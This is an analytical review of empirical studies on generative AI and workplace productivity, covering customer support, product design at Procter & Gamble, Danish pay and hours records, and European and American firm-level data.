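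Block, a payments company, tied AI to a financial measure, gross profit per employee, which it expected to double to $2 million as it cut nearly half its workforce (Estrada, 2026, *Why Block's COO is tracking 'gross profit per employee'*). The measure is closer to labour productivity than any count of code, and harder to inflate by writing more software. But halving the staff doubles it if gross profit holds steady, with or without AI. Many people suspected that Block was undoing its hiring from the pandemic, when its headcount had grown quickly while gross profit per employee hardly moved. The ratio will be better evidence that AI raised productivity if gross profit keeps growing for several years with the smaller staff, and grows faster than at similar payments companies that cut as many jobs without relying on AI.

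## Customer support and product design: two settings where AI gains carried further

A software change usually needs a colleague's approval before customers can use it, whereas a customer-support agent can often solve a problem alone, and the customer benefits as soon as the chat ends. If dependence on other people is what keeps faster individual work from raising a group's output, faster support agents should raise their department's output by about as much as their own.

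### A chat assistant for 5,172 support agents

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents at a large company that sells business software. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American firms by text chat. A typical chat took about 40 minutes, most of which agents spent working out what was wrong. The AI assistant read the conversation and suggested relevant company documentation, along with replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore.

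The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The company introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT. The assistant's developer had trained it further on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

Only two people were available to train new users, so agents got access at different times. In the average team, 5% of agents had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021. This staggered rollout allowed Brynjolfsson and colleagues to use difference-in-differences.

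| Measure | Before the tool | Change with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (9%) |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82% | +1.3 points, could be chance |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | no real change |
| Customers asking for a manager | about 6% of chats | down by almost a quarter |

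Managers tended to give the tool to stronger agents first. Ignoring this would raise the estimated gain in problems solved per hour from 15% to 24%. A small pilot in August 2020, which assigned the tool by lottery, gave results similar to the 15%. In 2023 Brynjolfsson and colleagues had estimated the gain at 14%, and articles still quote that figure.

New and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. The least skilled fifth of agents became 36% more productive. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. With the tool, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

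New agents seem to have learned from the assistant what the best agents already knew. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it, although breakdowns were rare and the estimates are noisy. A company whose support staff rarely leave would probably gain less than 15%, because it has fewer beginners. Contact centres tend to have many beginners, since about 60% of agents leave each year by industry estimates.

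The tool may also have reduced turnover among new agents. Usually 25% of agents with less than six months in the job left, but the share was about 10 percentage points lower among those with the tool. This evidence is weaker than the rest because managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay.

### Why the gain added up

When people work independently, a department's output is the sum of what each person produces. If ten agents each go from solving 1.97 problems an hour to 2.27, a gain of 15%, their combined output also rises 15%, from 19.7 to 22.7. In a process with several steps, only a gain at the bottleneck would raise total output in this way.

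The company had also made it hard for agents to keep the time they saved for themselves. It gave each new chat to whichever agent was free, so an agent who finished early soon had another customer. Bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour made up an estimated 20 to 40% of pay, and each solved problem counted towards a measure the company already tracked. The office workers who saved time on email with Copilot, by contrast, could spend it on anything.

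Customers could still ask for a supervisor, and the tool reduced the load on those supervisors. With 15% more chats and a quarter fewer requests per chat, supervisors would face about 14% fewer requests in total. At the software company that doubled its output, by contrast, the load on each reviewer doubled. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data only on requests, so the number of chats that supervisors took over may have changed by a different amount.

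The 15% could still overstate the department's gain. Shorter chats account for a rise of only about 9% in chats per hour, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the rest to agents handling more chats at once. But all the agents drew on the same supply of customers. In a quiet hour, an agent who finishes first takes the next customer while a colleague without the tool waits. The extra chat raises the measured gain, and the colleague's idle time raises it further. This would hardly matter if customers were usually queueing.

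### Customers decide how many chats there are

Customers contact support when they have a problem, and faster agents do not increase the number of problems. Suppose a company has 100 agents who each spend 35 hours a week on chats. At the old speed they solve about 6,900 problems a week, and with the tool 87 agents could solve as many. The company can employ fewer people, keep all 100 and answer customers sooner, or find more customers.

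Customers can benefit a lot from faster answers. By the queue formula, if an agent who is busy 90% of the time gets 15% faster, the average time to finish a request, including the wait, falls by 60%. But if the company keeps the same support hours, its output per hour rises only if better service brings in money. If it cuts the hours instead, the gain may still be small. Support may account for only 10% of the company's hours, and saving 13% of those reduces the total by 1.3%. A firm whose whole business is answering other companies' customers could save far more, though its clients may then ask for lower prices.

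Companies also create some of the demand for support by failing to solve problems the first time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, customers contacted support again about the same issue within seven days after 43% of chats. If every chat carries that risk, an average problem takes 1/(1 − 0.43), or 1.75, chats. Cutting the repeat rate to 35% would reduce this to 1.54, or 12% fewer, and save about as many hours as the American company's assistant did.

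*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba randomly gave some Taobao agents an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested solutions. Chats became shorter and ratings rose, but customers contacted support again within three days about as often as before. Among the best agents, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose, apparently because these agents spent longer away in other chats while a customer was waiting. A company that counts finished chats counts a returning customer twice, so its total can rise without more problems being solved.

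### What support companies did with the gain

Newer systems chat with customers directly. In August 2024 Alibaba randomly assigned about half of 647 workers to supervise one on standard problems while handling everything else as usual. Fewer than 10% of chats were simple enough for the AI. Wang and colleagues found that chats became shorter on average and that customers rated the ones given to the AI much lower. However, the workers supervising it switched away from their other chats less often, and overall the service was faster with no material change in quality.

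This arrangement brings back a handover that support work had mostly avoided, and how well the worker's part of a chat goes depends on what happened in the AI's part. When the AI could not solve a problem, the worker could usually step in without harming the service. When the system transferred a chat because the customer was already annoyed, ratings suffered more, and workers sent fewer messages and looked for solutions less actively.

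Several companies have said they want to spend less on support staff. Salesforce, which sells AI agents to other businesses, cut 4,000 support jobs, and the remaining 5,000 people share the work with AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that TP, a large call-centre operator, wants to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The chief executive of TaskUs, another operator, has said AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%. The TP and TaskUs figures are a plan and a forecast, and all three companies have a commercial interest in what they say about AI.

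Global call-centre employment in October 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after no such fall since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs moved in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing. The timing points to AI, though other changes in the industry could have contributed. In August, Fortune reported that overseas call centres were still adding jobs, so sources disagree about how far the decline has spread.

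A fall of 5.3% is much smaller than the 13% of hours that the assistant could have saved at the American company. Many call centres may not have adopted such tools, or may have gained less from them. Cheaper support may also have increased demand for it. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI removes language barriers, which makes it easier to hire people in other countries. The study of the American company supports part of this argument, because the assistant made agents' English more fluent, particularly in the Philippines. Measuring how much more productive call centres have become would require a count of the problems they solved as well as headcounts.

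### One person with AI or two people without

Most work in large firms needs more than one kind of expertise. At Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, a researcher and someone from the commercial side typically develop early product ideas together. Senior executives there said that the difficulty of finding time to meet and the cultural divide between the two could lower the quality of this work. AI might help by making each of them faster or by letting one of them do the work alone.

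Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this with 791 of the company's professionals between May and July 2024. (The commonly quoted figure of 776 leaves out 15 people with incomplete surveys.) They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs of one researcher and one commercial colleague, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Everyone spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. Experts who did not know who had used AI then scored the proposals from 1 to 10.

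The table shows quality in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, relative to people working alone without AI.

| Who did the work | Proposals | Quality | Share rated in the top tenth | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 381 |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 412 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 886 |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 925 |

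Compared with proposals from one person without AI, those from a pair without AI scored about 6% higher and those from one person with AI scored almost 10% higher. Given the published margins of error, one person with AI could score anywhere from slightly below a pair without AI to well above it. So the experiment doesn't show that one person with AI does better than a pair, but it makes it unlikely that one person with AI does much worse.

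In the first version of the study, people working alone with AI also spent 16.4% less time on the task than those without it, and pairs with AI spent 12.7% less. Time is no longer a main measure in the published article. Most of the labour saving comes from needing one person instead of two, which would halve the hours even if nobody worked faster.

In this experiment, AI removed a handover, as IBM Credit did when it replaced a chain of specialists with one generalist. Someone working alone does not have to arrange meetings or wait for colleagues. The gains on GitHub and in Copilot's email logs came instead from speeding up one person's part, with the same number of people involved. Removing handovers could save more in larger teams, which have more coordinating to do, but the experiment included no team larger than two.

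AI seems to have supplied some of the missing expertise. When working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. People who did not normally develop products also did as well alone with AI as pairs without AI that included someone who normally did.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate how much of AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations but that of pairs by only 0.15. If 0.15 measures the help that anyone would get, it makes up about 40% of the individual's gain, and the other 60% comes from AI doing what a partner would have done. They call this split indicative, and it is very uncertain because both the gain for pairs and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance. If AI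 helped pairs as much as individuals, about one experiment in six would still show a difference at least this large.

### From a good idea to a product

The partners in the experiment were mostly strangers who worked together for one day by video call. Colleagues who have worked together for years may produce better ideas, so AI may have matched a weaker kind of team than companies normally rely on. Procter & Gamble also gave money to Harvard Business School, where several of the researchers work, and four of its employees co-authored the study. The experts did not know who had used AI, which gives some protection against bias in their scores.

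The proposals written with AI were more than twice as long. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not score better, which suggests that the experts were not simply rewarding length. But the experts had no time limit. If a manager had to read forty proposals before a meeting, the extra length could add hours of reading and offset the time the writers saved. The proposals written with AI also resembled one another more, so the manager might read more text for fewer distinct ideas.

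AI did not improve the next step, choosing among ideas. Each person or pair produced five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. People with AI still chose better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas tended to be better. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, although their lead over individuals with AI could be due to chance. A company that profits mainly from a few outstanding products might therefore keep its pairs and give them AI.

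Better ideas can increase a firm's successes even when it lacks the capacity to develop more of them. Suppose a business unit can afford to develop five products a year, each with a 10% chance of success. Doubling the number of proposals would still leave it with five products to launch, though it could be choosier. If AI raises each product's chance to 11%, the unit gets 10% more successes on average without any extra work in its laboratories or factories. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly suggest that a modest improvement could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

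Nobody knows whether higher scores on a written proposal raise those chances. The experts found AI-assisted proposals more novel but not significantly more feasible, and the researchers could not see which ones the company later developed or sold. The labour saved is also small compared with the work that follows, since Procter & Gamble still has to design, test, approve, manufacture and advertise the product. Those stages need both research and commercial staff, so the handover between them that AI removed from the first day would return later in the project.

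## Danish workplaces: time saved, pay and hours unchanged

The Procter & Gamble experiment lasted a day, and the study of support agents covered one employer. To find out whether AI has changed pay or working hours, researchers have to follow workers in many firms for years. They can do this in Denmark, where the national statistics office holds monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation and can send a survey to anyone's digital mailbox.

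In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard linked these records to surveys about AI chatbots from late 2023 and late 2024. They invited 115,000 people to each survey, from 11 occupations where chatbots ought to have an early effect: software developers, IT support staff, customer support agents, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, teachers, journalists, and workers in law, marketing and human resources. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the 2024 survey. The pay and hours records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used the same surveys, but its records stopped in June 2024.

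By late 2024, 43% of respondents had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and about 6% had one that banned it. Where the employer had taken no initiative, about 40% had used a chatbot at work. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and ran training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

### A saving of 3%

Chatbot users reported saving 3.0% of their working hours on average, or 2.8% in the 2025 version. That is about 70 minutes in a 40-hour week, close to the savings in the Copilot trials. Marketing professionals saved the most, at 6.1%, followed by software developers at 5.6%, while teachers saved 0.7%. About 40% of respondents had never used a chatbot at work, so the average across all workers in these jobs was closer to 1.8%.

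These figures are rough. People chose a range for the minutes they saved on a day when they used a chatbot, and the researchers combined this with how often they used one. They counted an answer of 15 to 60 minutes as 37.5 minutes, or 7.8% of an eight-hour day. For someone who used a chatbot once a week, that came to 1.6% of the week. The figures also rely on people's own impressions, and the developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

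Of the users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% mentioned extra breaks and 6% leisure. If these answers are accurate, workers kept little of the time for themselves, though some may not have wanted to admit to breaks or leisure in an official survey. "Other tasks" could include visiting a client or tidying a spreadsheet, so the answers don't show whether the extra work was worth as much as the time saved.

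### Why experiments find bigger gains

The support agents in the American study became 15% more productive. In an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for a writing task by 37%. But researchers choose tasks that suit the tool, and those tasks may be a small part of a job. If that kind of writing takes up 8% of someone's week, cutting the time it takes by 37% saves about 3% of the week.

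The typical Danish user turned to a chatbot only every third or fourth day. On those days, users spent 5 to 6% of their working time on it and saved 6 to 7%. Experiments have also concentrated on customer support, writing and programming, where Danish workers reported some of the largest savings. Accountants, teachers and financial advisers reported savings about half as large.

Humlum and Vestergaard add that experiments may show what happens when an employer introduces a tool carefully. Marketers and developers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported time savings of about 7%. Employers did not encourage use at random, but the pattern held when the researchers compared people with similar tasks in similar firms.

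The gap between the experimental and Danish results is in one respect wider than it looks. Experiments usually measure the average gain for everyone given a tool, whereas the Danish figure covers only people who chose to use one and presumably expected to benefit more than their colleagues.

### Pay and recorded hours

Chatbot users earned more than non-users of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation, by about 9% if their employers encouraged use and 4% if not. Both groups of users already earned more than similar non-users before ChatGPT existed, so Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences. They compared the change in users' pay since November 2022 with the change for non-users whose employers did not encourage chatbots.

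Users' pay and recorded hours had not risen or fallen relative to that group. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The 2025 version ruled out effects above 1%, but over a shorter period. Neither daily users nor people who reported saving more than an hour on each day of use had a detectable gain.

The estimates rule out the 3% rise in pay that users would have received if employers had passed on the full value of a 3% time saving. But employers rarely pass on nearly all of a productivity gain. The 2025 version cites research in which 5 to 15% of a gain in a firm's productivity reached its workers' pay. At that rate, a 3% saving would raise pay by 0.15 to 0.45%, which the Danish estimates can't distinguish from zero.

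A larger survey would hardly help, because similar workers' earnings changed by very different amounts over the period, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. In a simple comparison of 10,000 users with 10,000 non-users, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.8 points. Reducing that gap to 0.15 points would take more than 300,000 people in each group.

The evidence that little of the gain reached pay comes mainly from workers' own reports. About 97% said chatbots had not affected their earnings. By comparing the answers of workers who saved more time with those of workers who saved less, the 2025 version estimated that 3 to 7% of the saving reached pay, with the higher share at firms that encouraged use. For somebody earning 40,000 kroner a month, a 3% time saving is worth 1,200 kroner, of which 36 to 84 kroner would reach their pay. This share is at or below the low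 end of what economists find for other productivity gains, so it should not be treated as peculiar to AI.

Danish wage setting may have delayed some of the effect on pay. Collective agreements fix most teachers' pay centrally, so a teacher who plans lessons faster can't expect a rise for it. Software developers negotiate with their own employers, and their pay had not measurably changed either. But estimates for single occupations are much less precise, and most workers negotiate once a year, so they had about two chances by December 2024. Employers may need longer than that to notice which employees a chatbot has made more useful, particularly if those employees started using it without being asked.

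### Checking, setting up and changing jobs

Chatbots also created new tasks for 8% of users where employers had taken no initiative, and for about 17% where they had. Based on users' descriptions, about 35% of these tasks involved checking chatbots' output or making sure that people used the tools properly, and 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing procedures. Most of the rest involved using AI to produce drafts, ideas or analysis.

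Some of the extra work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. One in ten teachers in this group reported extra work, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to pupils' use of AI. Teachers who did use chatbots saved only 0.7% of their hours, so schools as a whole may have lost time.

Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that firms may be in the dip of a productivity J-curve. That is plausible for the work of fitting chatbots into procedures, which is an investment and should shrink once the procedures settle. But workers have to check drafts for as long as chatbots write them, and the time spent checking will not turn into a later gain unless the tools become reliable enough to need less of it. The survey counted the people who had taken on new tasks but not the hours they spent on them, so nobody can subtract the new work from the time saved.

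Users were also more likely to have moved into their current occupation since ChatGPT's launch. By December 2024 the difference was equivalent to about four full-time workers in every hundred. It was largest in IT support and also visible among office clerks, but absent in teaching and accounting, which require years of formal training. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may supply some of the expertise that newcomers lack.

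Another possible explanation is that people who have just started a new job find chatbots especially useful. The researchers point out that users and non-users had switched occupations at similar rates before ChatGPT, which they take as a sign of a real effect. But people who switched in 2021 were no longer newcomers when they answered the 2024 survey, so that pattern fits both explanations. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Most of those other workers had presumably stayed in their occupations, and people often switch for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot.

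### Fewer new hires in small firms

Total hours worked did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots relative to other workplaces, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. But the time saved could hardly have produced an effect much larger than that. In the 2025 version, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged them and 47% did elsewhere, and users saved roughly 2 to 4% of their time on average. If users saved 4% at the encouraging workplaces and 2% at the others, the savings across all staff were 3.3% and 0.9%. If every hour saved had reduced hours worked by an hour, the gap would have been 2.4%, just large enough to detect. If only half of the saved hours had done so, the gap would have been 1.2%, too small to detect.

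Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, make the same point about the United States. They re-estimated two comparisons of jobs more and less exposed to AI, and neither could rule out that all the time workers reported saving had turned into lower employment.

A newer Danish study did find lower employment at firms that adopted AI. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (2026), Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, economists at Denmark's central bank, used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023. Compared with firms that did not use AI, these firms' employment was 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. They had hired fewer people rather than dismissed more, and wages had not changed. The whole shortfall was in firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Larger adopters kept their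 headcount on trend but moved some of it out of the occupations most exposed to AI.

The two Danish studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end a year earlier, and because they surveyed individual workers, large workplaces count for more in their averages. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. They compared each firm with its own growth in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic. A small firm that grew fast then and adopted AI early might have slowed down anyway. If the shortfall is real and sales held up, small firms' output per worker must have risen a good deal, but Bonin and colleagues did not measure sales.

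Records from neighbouring countries mostly show little change overall. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that young people's share of employers' workforces in Sweden had fallen since generative AI arrived, but total demand for labour had not. Job advertisements there began to decline when interest rates rose, seven months before ChatGPT's release. *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2025) found no significant change in wages or employment in Finland in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

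### Could firms have produced more?

Output can rise while pay and hours stay the same. Suppose an accounting firm's staff save 3% of their hours and use the time to complete 3% more tax returns, with no change in their salaries or hours. Output per hour has risen by 3%, and the owners keep the gain or pass it on to clients in lower fees. Pay records would look the same if the staff had spent that time correcting chatbots' mistakes. The hours come from payroll data collected by the tax authorities, so they probably also don't show when a salaried employee goes home early.

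Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts after 2022, so they could not tell these cases apart. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used firm-level data from across Europe and found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4%.

The tools have also changed. About 80% of the Danish users had used ChatGPT, and coding agents spread only after the records end. Average time savings in the United States still look small. Meng and Chen cite surveys in which reported savings averaged 1.4 to 2.2% of hours across all workers, including those who do not use AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. But 9% of workers in that survey said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved.

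Eight hours is a fifth of a 40-hour week. If employers passed on even a tenth of that, pay would rise by 2%, which a study as precise as the Danish one could nearly detect. Linking a 2026 survey to pay records would therefore be a much stronger test than the 2024 data of whether savings reach workers, if the survey included enough of these heavy users.

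## Company accounts in Europe: a 4% gain, larger in bigger firms

The Danish records covered pay and hours but not what firms produced. Aldasoro and colleagues used company accounts and concluded that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4%. They took their data on firms from an annual survey by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, of senior managers at about 12,000 European firms. The bank has also surveyed 800 American firms since 2019. The researchers pooled the answers from 2019 to 2024 and matched them to the firms' balance sheets. The survey leaves out financial companies and firms with fewer than five employees.

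It asks whether a firm uses "big data analytics and artificial intelligence", and gives machine learning, language processing and robotic process automation (software that does routine office tasks) as examples. A retailer that forecasts its sales with machine learning counts as an AI user, and so does a law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, so much of the evidence concerns older, predictive tools.

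Firms that used AI were already different from those that did not. Weighted by value added, 45% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. Among users, 71% had a formal system for tracking performance against targets, compared with 46% of non-users. Users sold about 16% more per employee than non-users of similar size and age in the same country, industry and year, but much of that gap probably existed before they adopted AI.

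### Borrowing the answer from American firms

To remove the effect of productive firms adopting AI first, Aldasoro and colleagues predicted each European firm's AI use from similar American firms and ignored what the firm itself said. For a French furniture maker with 120 employees, for example, the prediction would come from American firms like it.

1. Find the American firms in the same industry and size class.
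2. Compare them with the French firm on four traits: investment per employee, whether the firm has issued bonds or shares, whether it has introduced new products or processes, and whether it tracks performance formally.
3. Pick the five American firms that are most similar on these traits taken together.
4. If at least three of the five use AI, count the French firm as an AI user. Otherwise count it as a non-user.
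5. Compare sales per employee at the European firms counted as users with sales per employee at the rest, allowing for country, industry, year, size, age, assets, investment, profitability and debt.

An unusually ambitious French manager might adopt AI and also raise productivity in other ways, but cannot affect what five American firms do. Because the prediction is based on those American firms, it leaves out the French firm's own reasons for adopting AI.

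This method works only if the American firms' AI use is linked to the French firm's productivity solely through the French firm's own AI use. The four traits make that doubtful. American firms that formally tracked performance were 12 percentage points more likely to use AI than otherwise similar firms, so a well-run French firm is more likely to be matched with AI users. Well-run firms are probably more productive with or without AI, and the final comparison does not control for performance tracking or innovation, so some of the 4% may be the effect of good management.

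The size of the estimate is also hard to interpret, because Aldasoro and colleagues do not convert the difference between the groups into a gain per actual user, as the researchers in the Copilot trial did, or report how well the American matches predict European firms' AI use. If firms with AI-using matches were 20 percentage points more likely to use AI, a 4% difference between the groups would imply a gain of about 20% for each adopter. A gain that large is difficult to believe, and good management is a more likely explanation for at least part of the difference.

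The estimate based on firms' own answers about AI, with the same controls, is 2.8%. If the most productive firms adopted first, correcting for that should have lowered the estimate, but it rose to 4.1%. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error on the 4.1% runs from under 1% to about 8%. These estimates are for sales per employee, which rises if a firm buys in work that its own staff used to do. For value added per employee, the usual measure of labour productivity, the estimate is 3.4%, and its margin of error includes zero.

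### A higher level, not faster growth

The 4% is a difference in the level of productivity between firms, not extra growth every year. A firm whose output per worker starts at 100 and grows by 1% a year reaches 110 after ten years. A one-time gain of 4% would raise that to 115, while an extra four percentage points of growth every year would raise it to 163.

The effect on a whole economy is smaller because only some firms adopt AI. If firms with a quarter of all workers adopted it over ten years and each gained 4%, national output per worker would rise by about 1% in total, or 0.1% a year. It would rise further only if more firms adopted AI or the tools improved.

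### Jobs, pay and capital

Aldasoro and colleagues found no clear loss of jobs. Employment was 1.2% lower at firms with AI-using matches, which could be chance, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than about 3%. But they compared firms within the same size band, so a firm that shrank from 260 employees to 240 would count as medium-sized rather than as a large firm that had cut jobs.

The researchers conclude that AI raises productivity through capital deepening, meaning that each worker has more equipment and software. They infer this from higher productivity and unchanged employment, and do not measure capital per worker. The same results would appear if firms had become better at using their existing capital. The 4% gain also comes from comparing firms with similar total assets a year earlier, which should remove part of any gain that came from owning more capital.

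Average pay was 3.3% higher at firms whose matches used AI. That is surprisingly close to the 4% productivity gain, which would raise pay by at most 0.6% at the usual rates cited in the Danish study. A simpler explanation is that these firms employed more skilled people, who earn and produce more with or without AI.

### Large firms gained, small firms did not

The researchers repeated the comparison separately for four sizes of firm.

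| Employees | Difference in sales per employee | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | −5.9% | −19% to +7% |
| 10 to 49 | −4.1% | −13% to +5% |
| 50 to 249 | +4.0% | −1% to +9% |
| 250 or more | +7.9% | +3% to +13% |

Only the result for the largest firms is clearly different from zero, and the gap between medium and large firms could be due to chance. The 12-point gap between large firms and those with 10 to 49 employees would arise by chance about one time in 50. But these margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the matching, which widened the margin for the main estimate by about a quarter. A similar widening here would raise that chance to about one in 15.

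Large firms gained most in this survey, which is hard to explain if meetings and approval queues decide what a large firm gets from new technology, because large firms have more layers of approval and more people to coordinate. They may still lose much of what AI could give them. The survey does not record how much faster individual tasks became, so nobody can compare the 7.9% gain with what an organisation without queues would have gained.

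The pattern may arise partly because AI takes staff time to run. Suppose a system needs two people to look after it and lets everyone else sell 5% more. In a firm of 20, the other 18 sell as much as 18.9 people did before, so sales per employee fall by 5.5%. In a firm of 1,000, they rise by 4.8%. The survey records spending on software, data and training, so its data could be used to test part of this explanation. If small firms that spent heavily relative to their assets still gained nothing, the staff time needed to run AI would be a more likely cause than underinvestment. The researchers split firms by size and by spending, but not by both at once.

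Large firms may also use AI more intensively. The survey data could be used to test this too, since firms reported whether they use AI in parts of the business or have organised the whole business around it, but the researchers combined the two answers. A December 2025 survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) gives some evidence against this explanation. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, report that 87% of large firms and 60% of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI, but the share that used it significantly was about 7 to 8% at every size.

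Large firms also have more sales and production records for a forecasting system to learn from, but the survey does not measure how much data a firm holds.

The result for small firms could be a product of the method, which uses a few hundred American firms a year to represent thousands of European ones across many industries and sizes. If the matches predict AI use poorly among small firms, the estimated effect for those firms will tend towards zero even if AI helps them. Aldasoro and colleagues could check this by reporting how accurate the predictions are for each firm size.

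Finally, large adopters may have taken customers from smaller rivals. In that case, industries that use more AI should not become more productive than others. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI, in both Europe and the United States, though they do not claim that AI was the cause.

The Danish central bank's study found that small firms that adopted AI had hired fewer people than expected by late 2025, which seems to conflict with the European result for small firms. If their sales per employee had not risen, their sales must also have been lower than expected. But the Danish study covers a later period, when tools were better, so small firms may have started to gain after the European data end.

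### Spending on software, data and training

The estimated gain from AI was 2.4 points larger for each extra 1% of total assets that a firm spent on software and data, and 5.9 points larger for each extra 1% spent on training. For a firm with €10 million of assets, 1% is €100,000 a year, a large training budget for most firms of that size. Spending on buildings added 0.7 points, and spending on machinery or research added nothing detectable.

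These firms chose how much to spend on training, and those that expected AI to help them most had the strongest reason to spend more. The figures therefore do not show that spending more on training could fix a firm's disappointing results.

The histories of electric motors and computers suggest that reorganising work should matter most. In the survey, the estimated extra gain from spending on organisation and business processes was 1.2 points, which could be chance, but the margin of error also includes an effect larger than that of software. Firms often don't record reorganisation as investment, so the survey probably misses much of it.

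### The euro area and Italy

The ECB survey covered about 6,000 firms in 12 countries and found no average difference in productivity between AI users and non-users. The survey does not measure output per worker, so Ferrando and colleagues count a firm as having become more productive if its sales rose over the past three or six months while its staff did not, or if its staff fell while its sales held steady. They exclude firms whose sales and staff both rose, because the answers do not show which grew faster.

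This does not contradict a 4% gain in the level of productivity. A firm that adopted AI in 2023 and became 4% more productive that year would look like any other firm in late 2025, because the measure only detects recent changes. Information technology and research was the one sector where AI users, even occasional ones, were more likely to report a recent rise. Ferrando and colleagues also found no sign of job losses.

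The Bank of Italy's study appears to agree with the 4%. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, surveyed firms with at least 50 employees in the third quarter of 2024. About 11% already used AI, under a broad definition that included cloud computing and robotics. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare these firms with the third of firms that called AI unimportant to their business, before and after the end of 2022. Value added per employee rose by about 4.4% more at the adopters, according to the paper's table of results, though the figure in its text is 5.2%. Total employment did not change, but office jobs rose by about 2% and manual jobs fell by about 7%. The employment records for these comparisons end in 2023.

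The two studies agree, but they measure different things. Ropele and Tagliabracci control for each firm's sales and number of employees, so their estimate cannot include any increase in sales per worker. It shows that adopters kept more of each euro of sales after paying for materials, energy and services. The European estimate is a difference in sales per worker. Both effects could be real, but neither study confirms the other.

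The survey also had no question about when firms adopted AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci treated all adopters as having started in 2023, so anything else that improved adopters' margins from that year would count as an effect of AI. In a later Bank of Italy paper, *L'adozione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026) concluded that no significant effect on firms' productivity was visible yet, despite the gains in individual tasks.

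### American factories: productivity fell first

The US Census Bureau's surveys of manufacturers suggest the opposite, at least at first. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used some form of AI in 2021. This was industrial AI, such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts when a machine will fail, and the data predate ChatGPT.

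In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), the same team found that AI users looked more productive in a simple comparison, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for size and industry. When the researchers also controlled for management practices and capital, plants with AI use one standard deviation higher had 1.3% lower total factor productivity. A separate comparison of the same businesses in 2012 and 2017 showed a fall of about 2%. The European study controls for assets but not for management practices, so its 4% gain might also shrink or turn negative with better controls.

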